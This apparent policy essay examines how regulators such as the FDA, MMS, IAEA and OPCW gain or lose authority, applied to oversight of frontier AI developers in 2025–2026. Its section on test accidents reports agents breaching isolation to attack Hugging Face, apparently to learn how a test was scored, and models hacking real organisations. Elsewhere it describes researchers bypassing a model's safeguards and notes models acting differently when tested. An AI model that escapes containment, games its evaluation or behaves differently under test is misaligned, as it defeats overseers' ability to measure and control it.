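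In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these commissions so much power if it had known the president would control them. Gorsuch added that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take that power back.

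After this ruling, Congress probably can't stop the president from firing members of a commission that gives binding orders to AI developers. Congress could still require commissioners from both parties to agree before the commission acts, but the commission would then be slower to respond to a dangerous model.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, partly because its predecessor had promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. The commission has five seats, and the law gave its members the same protection from dismissal that FTC commissioners had.

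On 23 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order to reform the commission. In it he complained that only two of the reactors the commission had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, and told the commission to rewrite its regulations and reconsider its assumptions about the harm from low doses of radiation. Three weeks later he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden, without giving a reason. In September the two remaining Democrats told a Senate committee that he might dismiss them too. The decision in *Slaughter* probably means he could have done so lawfully, since the commission also issues binding rules.

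E&E News reported in July 2025 that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting programme, had met leaders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and told them the administration expected them to "rubber stamp" reactors already tested by the Energy or Defense departments. The report relied on unnamed people who knew about the meeting.

Congress, like Trump, wanted faster licensing. In 2024 it had passed a law, with support from both parties, directing the commission to license reactors more efficiently. In December 2025 the commission's staff finished the safety review of a planned TerraPower reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally scheduled. The faster review could reflect better management or less care, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. Reactor accidents are so rare that it may take decades to find out from the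 accident record.

The nuclear industry had wanted faster approvals for years. If reviewers become less careful, the public will face much the same risk as under corrosive capture, even though the pressure came from the White House. Presidential control protects the public from an industry only when the president and the industry want different things.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

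The Trump administration and Anthropic were in dispute before the government suspended two of the company's models in June 2026. Earlier that year, the Department of Defense had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received that label before. A court blocked the resulting sanctions with a preliminary injunction. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in the case, called the sanctions retaliation.

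On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

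The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model for the first time, according to HSF Kramer. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that critics said the export controls amounted to licensing anyway.

Officials had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, states in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code.

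Anthropic chose not to challenge the controls in court. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to important new models, help from its staff and computing power for their research. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

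A developer might prefer to negotiate because a lawsuit could keep its model off the market for longer. Suppose it earns $20 million a day from its newest model. It would lose $1.2 billion in sales during a 60-day lawsuit, even if it won, but only $360 million if it made concessions and got the model back after 18 days. A judge might block the order sooner, but a developer can't count on that when the government cites national security. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and a threat to switch off its models would have made the share sale more uncertain.

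The suspension also hurt people who had no part in the negotiations. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access. Chatham House reports that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it.

The letter gave so little explanation that outsiders had no good way to tell whether the suspension was punishment or caution, and other developers couldn't learn from it what to avoid. The earlier dispute makes the suspension look like punishment. But in the same month the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A model that finds software flaws is also a real security concern, and the controls lasted only 18 days.

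Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the government had shown it would remove models "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The industry had donated heavily to Trump in the hope of less regulation, but by the end of June some of its executives were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

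### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the following months the administration made its dealings with developers more regular but not binding. In early August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Unpublished rules favour the companies at the meeting, because everyone else has to guess what the government wants.

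On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the four layers of checks it sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's dangerous capabilities and stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
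- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others

The accord is voluntary, although its text suggests that these steps might later become law. It could already have some legal force, because Arnold & Porter warns that a company that breaks a public promise may face a case for deceptive practices. The FTC brings such cases, and since *Slaughter* the president can dismiss its commissioners at will. His administration could therefore pursue one company's broken promise and ignore another's.

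On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel chief Scott Kupor as members. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members too.

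Trump can dismiss all of these officials except Vance. Industry influence is still a concern despite their closeness to him, because Kupor used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and Michael is to build a system for receiving incident reports. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

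The Justice Department announced its own AI task force in November. Prosecutors may have to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. According to the National Law Review, the task force doesn't appear to have formal power to approve or block cases. However, notification could slow investigations, and it gives a company's lawyers another place to make their case. It could prevent inconsistent prosecutions, but it could also make it easier for political appointees to protect a favoured company.

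Members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

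The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Companies will hire their own auditors, who will have the same reason to please their clients as the auditors in Gujarat had. The accord also sets no penalty for missing a date, so the consequences will depend largely on how the administration feels about the company.

### Presidential regulation and its critics

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation". According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, they mean regulation based on the president's own powers under statutes or the Constitution. An agency making an ordinary rule generally has to publish a draft, consider comments and be ready to defend the result in court. But judges defer heavily to presidents on foreign affairs, and the limits of foreign affairs are often unclear. A president can avoid much of this scrutiny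 by treating a product sold at home as a matter of national security. The June directive did this by restricting foreign users, which led Anthropic to cut off Americans as well.

Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, argue that regulation by the president is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary administrative law. They expect it to become more common, partly because agencies now face closer scrutiny when they act in the usual way. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply this account to the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which the government lifted after informal negotiations.

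Supporters of presidential control dispute the claim about accountability. In *Slaughter*, Roberts argued that people know whom to blame when officials depend on the president and the president depends on voters. He also doubted that protecting commissioners from the president makes them neutral experts, and said it often just makes them more subservient to Congress.

An elected president can also end capture, as President Carter arguably did when he appointed Alfred Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board. Elected officials could similarly correct examiners who share a mistaken outlook. If the people who test AI models exaggerate catastrophic risks, as some critics believe, voters need a way to overrule them.

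These arguments are stronger for general policy than for decisions about a single company. Voters can judge a president on how strictly he regulates AI, but hardly anyone will change their vote because of how he treated one developer, and he may be able to keep his reasons secret.

Companies can have a financial reason to donate to a cause the president likes, even if nobody in government asks them to. Suppose a $5 million donation would reduce the risk of an 18-day suspension by two percentage points. If the suspension would cost the company $360 million, the donation saves it $7.2 million on average, which is more than the donation cost.

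Access to the president can also give an industry influence over regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. If a president blocked a regulator at a company's request and the public was worse off, that would be capture, even though the president is supposed to prevent it.

Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power a few days before the June directive. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that the company had therefore in effect asked for the directive. But Amodei had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and Anthropic objected that the directive did not come from a fair and transparent process set out in law.

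The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would come closer to that process, because the developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. These steps would make it harder to punish a developer without evidence, but they would do much less to stop a president from protecting a developer he likes, because American courts rarely force officials to act against a company.

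## How oversight bodies lose their authority

A regulator cannot check everything an industry does, so it needs companies, judges and legislators to believe it is competent and fair. If it loses their trust, it can keep all its legal powers and still face companies that stall and a budget that nobody defends.

### How a reputation becomes power

The FDA is the usual example of a regulator with a strong reputation. *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's 2010 history of the agency, treats reputation as what an agency's many audiences believe about its abilities and purpose. Scientists care whether its methods are sound, judges care whether it followed the proper procedure, and patients mostly care whether it protects them. One decision can please some audiences and anger others, as when the FDA demands another trial of a drug that dying patients want now.

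A good reputation saves an agency a lot of work. A drug company that expects reviewers to find a flaw in its application will fix the flaw first, or not apply. If judges think the reviewers are experts, the company has little hope of winning in court. Politicians also have to be careful in dealing with the agency. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter says the public finds the agency's reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe.

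The FDA owes much of that belief to its handling of thalidomide. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the month before. Under the law of the time, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that Merrell's evidence of safety was incomplete, and she repeated the objection each time the company resubmitted. Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who backed her.

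Kelsey was worried about nerve damage, which a British doctor had reported, and she asked Merrell to show that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. She didn't know that it harmed unborn babies. In November 1961 a West German doctor linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, including about 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors.

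*The Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in August. In October Congress passed a drug bill that had been struggling in the Senate. Kelsey's refusal had helped make the FDA a full licensing body. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it before the FDA approved it.

Reviewers of Carpenter's book disagreed about what this history shows. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* reads it as regulators entrenching and extending their own power. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* praises the scholarship but finds less insight into what motivates regulators. The thalidomide case can't settle the question, because an official who cared only about patients and one who cared only about the agency's reputation would both have refused to approve the drug. They would disagree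 about a drug that is probably good for patients but risky for the agency to approve.

### Two errors

A regulator can approve a harmful product or block a safe one. The victims of a harmful drug can be identified and have doctors and lawyers, but people who might have benefited from a blocked drug usually don't know it exists. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, complained that he couldn't find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

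Suppose a harmful product would do as much damage as a safe one would do good. An official who cared only about the public would approve any product with less than a 50% chance of being harmful. Now let p be that chance, a the chance that people blame the official for approving a harmful product, and b the chance that they blame her for blocking a safe one. An official who wants to avoid blame approves only if

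p × a < (1 − p) × b, which means p < b / (a + b).

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, she approves only products with less than a 10% chance of being harmful. She would block one with a 20% chance, even though the public would gain from it on average.

Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients had lost more from the drugs a 1962 law kept off the market than they had gained from its stricter tests. The number of new drugs fell by more than half after Congress passed the law, but drug launches fell in Britain too, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

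People notice when a regulator holds back a beneficial product if they know what they are missing. In October 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters over slow access to experimental drugs. They knew which drugs they wanted, and they were already organised. The agency later widened early access, and in 1992 it created a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases.

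### A visible failure: the Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. BP's well then leaked about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and inspected the rigs. Within a month of the explosion, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency to be broken up.

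The presidential commission on the spill found that demand for revenue and industry pressure for faster permits had often combined to push MMS to put safety second, according to *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (Graham and Reilly, 2011), which its leaders gave to Congress. The commission also found that American offshore workers died at a higher rate per hour worked than those in Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia.

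*Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010), a memo by the majority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, lists warnings that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had received before the Deepwater Horizon spill. Between 2001 and 2004, consultants questioned whether blowout preventers, the devices that should seal a well in an emergency, could reliably cut through drill pipe. From 2003 MMS required companies to submit evidence that theirs could, but an MMS engineer who reviewed drilling applications later testified that nobody had ever told him to look for it. MMS also considered rules on how to cement a well but dropped the idea after a committee of offshore operators objected. In its environmental study for the area, MMS put the most likely large spill at 4,600 barrels, less than a thousandth of what leaked.

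Some of this looks like corrosive capture, but MMS was also very short of people. It had 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. That was about as many inspectors as in 1985, while the number of producing deepwater wells had grown from 65 to 602. "We were starved," the deputy director of its successor told the commission (Snow, *Watching Government*, 2010). The commission thought MMS should not take the blame alone, because industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight (*Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011).

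Congress paid little attention to offshore regulation in the years before 2010. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counted the congressional hearings at which MMS or its successors testified. Between 1982 and 1995, offshore regulation was a substantial topic at 22 of them. Between 1996 and 2009, only one hearing dealt with regulation to any important extent, and it was mainly about drilling on land. In 2010 there were 13.

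MMS had already damaged its reputation in 2008, when investigators reported that staff had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts. Carrigan points out that these employees worked in the revenue division, which was based in Colorado and did not oversee drilling. The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses had helped cause the blowout. But after the spill, President Obama mentioned the earlier corruption when he explained why he was splitting the agency.

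Japan also replaced its nuclear safety agency after Fukushima, but a new name can reassure people without much else changing. Carrigan reports that MMS's two offshore successors kept the same computer system and the same New Orleans office, where staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle issues. He considers the break-up largely symbolic. Other reforms did more, such as requiring safety plans that independent auditors check. Public concern had faded by then. People who put economic growth ahead of the environment led by 15 percentage points in a poll taken a month before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and by 18 points less than a year after it.

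### Partisan attack on a working body

The Office of Technology Assessment lost its authority without any comparable failure. It closed on 29 September 1995, according to its archive at Princeton University, after advising Congress on scientific questions for 23 years. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described it as widely praised for impartial advice. Its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

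Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink government. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, they argued that closing the Office of Technology Assessment would save money and that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. The office cost only about $22 million a year, but the new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending first, and the office was an easy choice because few voters supported it. Some conservatives also resented its reports from the 1980s, which had doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defence would work, but the office's opponents could close it without showing that those reports were wrong.

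Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the law that created it, and technology assessment for Congress mostly stopped. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) from 2002 to 2019, fewer than one a year. The GAO did not set up a dedicated science unit until 2019.

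The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had much stronger protection. Congress created it in 2010 to police lenders, and funded it through the Federal Reserve so that later Congresses couldn't defund it through the annual budget. Many Republicans and bankers objected from the start that this made the bureau unaccountable. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed its director, and its new acting head, Russell Vought, told the staff to stop nearly all their work. In April he tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but the courts delayed the plan. In July Congress cut the maximum amount the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half.

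Government lawyers then argued that the Federal Reserve, which was losing money, had no earnings for the bureau to draw on. A judge rejected this argument in December 2025, and Vought requested $145 million the following month.

The bureau's supporters say it returned about $21 billion to consumers, while its critics say it exceeded its powers and made credit more expensive. Vought could halt its work without settling either claim. The statute has so far kept the bureau in existence, but lenders can see that hardly anyone is enforcing the law.

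### Collapse before work begins

On 27 April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security revealed that it had set up a Disinformation Governance Board. The department described it as an internal working group that would coordinate its agencies' responses to false information, such as smugglers' lies to migrants. The board had no power to remove anything from the internet, but the department had not published a charter, and the name made it sound much more powerful. Republicans called it a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and attacked its director, Nina Jankowicz, over her past comments.

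Three weeks later the department suspended the board, and Jankowicz resigned. In August the department abolished the board on the advice of an outside council, which saw no need for it. Some of the criticism was reasonable. Civil-liberties groups that were not allied with the Republicans also worried about a security department judging what was false. Alejandro Mayorkas, the department's secretary, admitted that it could have explained the board better.

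An established agency can answer an attack by pointing to its record, but the board didn't have one yet, so most people heard only its opponents' description of it.

### How often agencies end

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) traced 426 agencies that the US government had created since 1946 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. Lewis reports this as 62%, but those counts give 59%, which is also the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

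Politics explained much of the risk that an agency would end. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year when the sitting president and the president who oversaw its creation came from different parties. If the risk is 2% a year under presidents of the same party, an agency has an 18% chance of ending within ten years. Under presidents of the other party, the chance is 29%. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those that rested on executive action. The American testing center for AI has no statute, so it belongs to the group more likely to end.

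These figures overstate how often oversight itself stops, because governments usually move an agency's functions elsewhere when they close it. Lewis also left out purely advisory bodies. Carpenter and Lewis note in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that closing an agency has a serious downside for politicians because they can't easily reverse it.

Good performance may do little to protect an agency from closure. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that those that did badly against their targets were no more likely to be closed than the others. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. The replacements performed no better.

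### The charge of capture

Opponents can discredit a rule by saying that an industry wrote it. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on his fears about where AI was heading. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups. California had just enacted SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that Anthropic had endorsed.

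Dario Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies, and that SB 53 spares developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that the company would prefer a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks had shown that Anthropic wanted the law, but not that the law was bad for the public or that Anthropic meant it to hurt competitors. The exemption is evidence against both of those claims. Amodei's reply doesn't rule out self-interest, because a company that markets itself as careful benefits when the law rewards caution.

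An accusation of regulatory capture can do damage even if nobody ever proves it. Once people believe that Anthropic designed a rule, an official who clears one of its models or penalises a start-up seems to be doing the company a favour, even if she has never met anyone who works there. The same accusation can be made against the accuser. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, and his critics said that he was the one serving an industry. He disputed the report.

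### The renamed AI institutes

The British and American institutes have already faced a mild form of partisan attack. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included evaluating foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign rules on American companies.

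Neither institute had suffered a public failure. In both countries the word "safety" had come to suggest policing what models say, which made it a political liability. The British institute kept its technical team and went on testing models for dangerous capabilities, so dropping the contested subjects may have protected the rest of its work. But nobody in either institute now has a clear mandate to examine the harms that ministers dropped.

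The American change also affects how other countries see the center. In September 2025, the center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but foreign governments have reason to discount it because the center's mission now includes promoting American AI.

### Accidents during tests

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can cause harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking ability. Engineers had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but according to METR's report, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

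Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The Anadolu Agency reported that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

The developers took most of the public criticism for these incidents. A public institute or licensed examiner might find a similar accident harder to survive, because it has little to offer except care and competence, while a developer has customers who need its products. Opponents of compulsory testing could argue that it creates the danger it is supposed to detect. Supporters could reply that a model which breaks out of a test would probably cause trouble without one, and that the answer is better containment. Either way, the halt at Anthropic shows that accidents can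 reduce outside testing.

### Cleared models and false alarms

An examiner who clears enough models will eventually clear one that does serious damage. Suppose a careful examiner clears 20 models a year, and each has a 2% chance of later being involved in a serious incident. Over five years, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Some of these failures will be nobody's fault, particularly if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, but critics will see only that the examiner certified a model that went on to do damage.

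The FAA lost some of its authority abroad after a single failure, its certification of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. European officials then insisted on reviewing the design themselves instead of relying on the FAA's approval. If other countries had agreed to accept an AI examiner's certificates, a similar failure could lead them to stop just as quickly.

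Warnings that don't come true also erode authority, but more slowly. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce convincing fake text. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics have cited the episode ever since as proof that developers exaggerate danger.

Officials can lose their jobs when they raise a false alarm and the precautions do harm. In 1976 American health officials feared a deadly swine flu epidemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but several hundred people developed a paralysing nerve disorder that investigators linked to the vaccine, and the government stopped the campaign in December. Early the next year the new administration removed David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control.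 His decision to recommend vaccination may still have been right given what he knew at the time.

### Which error would people blame an AI regulator for?

People mostly blame drug regulators for approving something harmful, but they might at first blame AI regulators mostly for blocking models. A blocked model has a well-known owner with lobbyists and customers who can say exactly what they lost. When the government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, people complained immediately, and a customer sued.

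Harm from an approved model is often harder to trace. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. If the chance of blame is 0.2 for approving a harmful model and 0.8 for blocking a safe one, the earlier formula gives a blocking threshold of 80%. An official who wanted to avoid blame would approve a model that was 75% likely to be harmful. If the harm could be catastrophic, the public would want a threshold far below 50%.

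These numbers are invented, and they would change abruptly after a single disaster that investigators could trace to an approved model. The official would then have strong reason to refuse anything doubtful, as Schmidt thought FDA staff did. So the same regulator could be too lenient for years and then too strict, without any change in what it knew about the models.

A frontier AI regulator would get little credit for disasters it prevented. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax. They could point to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less and also had few problems. Engineers replied that those countries depended less on computers and had benefited from repairs made elsewhere, but the dispute was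 never fully settled.

Kelsey got the credit for stopping thalidomide because companies had sold it in other countries, where Americans could see the harm she had spared them. Developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at once, and a refusal in its home country might stop it everywhere. The best evidence that the refusal was right might then be the harm done by a rival's model with similar abilities.

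## Inspection bodies imposed by treaty

A national regulator can't stop a foreign developer from releasing a model similar to one it has blocked, so some people want an international body to inspect AI development under a treaty. That body would have to inspect states, or companies that states protect, and a state can resist in ways a company can't. A state can turn inspectors away at the border, stop paying its share of the body's budget, withdraw from the treaty, or campaign to remove the body's head. It usually also has a vote on the body's budget and leadership.

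### What the nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The American offshore drilling regulator had a similar double role, but in the IAEA's case promotion helps persuade states to accept inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to allow inspections, and in return they can expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

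The agency's worst failure happened instead because its routine inspections covered only the material a state had declared. In the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year and found the declared uranium where it should be. Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at the same centre where the inspectors didn't look. After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered a programme that had employed thousands of people. Western intelligence agencies had missed most of it too.

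In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare much more than before, including its uranium mines and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can demand to see other buildings on a nuclear site, sometimes with two hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to check for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 and followed it for some years but never ratified it.

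The agency did much better in Iraq in 2003. That March its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that the documents the United States had supplied as evidence of an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. Vice President Dick Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong, but after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The American government tried to block ElBaradei's reappointment in 2005 but found little support, and he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

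### Iran since 2025

Iran has kept inspectors away from its most important sites without leaving the treaty. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, which the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the IAEA's report of November 2026, lists the main events. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States struck three of them on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

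On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's current head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that no state could suspend its agreement. He and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites but not to the key ones, according to ABNA's *Grossi*. On 20 November the board passed another resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

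A second war began in February 2026. In September, the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By mid-November, inspectors' only recent visit had been to the Bushehr power plant. Before the first strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. The agency doesn't know what happened to this uranium. It hasn't found that Iran diverted any, but it can't rule that out.

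An Iranian deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Iran may be hiding something, but any state that expects to be bombed has a reason not to tell outsiders where its valuable material is.

North Korea went further. In 1993 it responded to a demand to inspect two suspected waste sites by announcing that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, but ten years later it expelled the inspectors and left, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

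### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, took office in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second term ending in May 2005.

In February 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, and it later accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and damage to staff morale. Bustani says the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. American officials have denied that this was the reason.

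Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. Its *Judgment No. 2232* records the votes. In March 2002 the United States proposed a no-confidence motion in the OPCW's executive council, where 17 members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. That fell short of the required two-thirds, so the United States called a special session of all the member states. On 22 April they dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, which meant that fewer than half of the states present had voted to remove him.

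Bustani claimed that the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget, had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The tribunal didn't rule on that claim, but such a threat would help explain the abstentions, since a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel could abstain.

The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. The judges disagreed and set the dismissal aside in July 2003. They held that letting members dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, received his lost pay and €50,000 in moral damages. He had asked for €1 million, which he planned to give to the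 OPCW's programme for developing countries.

The ruling came 15 months after the vote, and the OPCW, not the United States, had to pay the damages. The prospect of losing in court may therefore not deter a government that wants to remove an official. The organisation survived, and by 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared.

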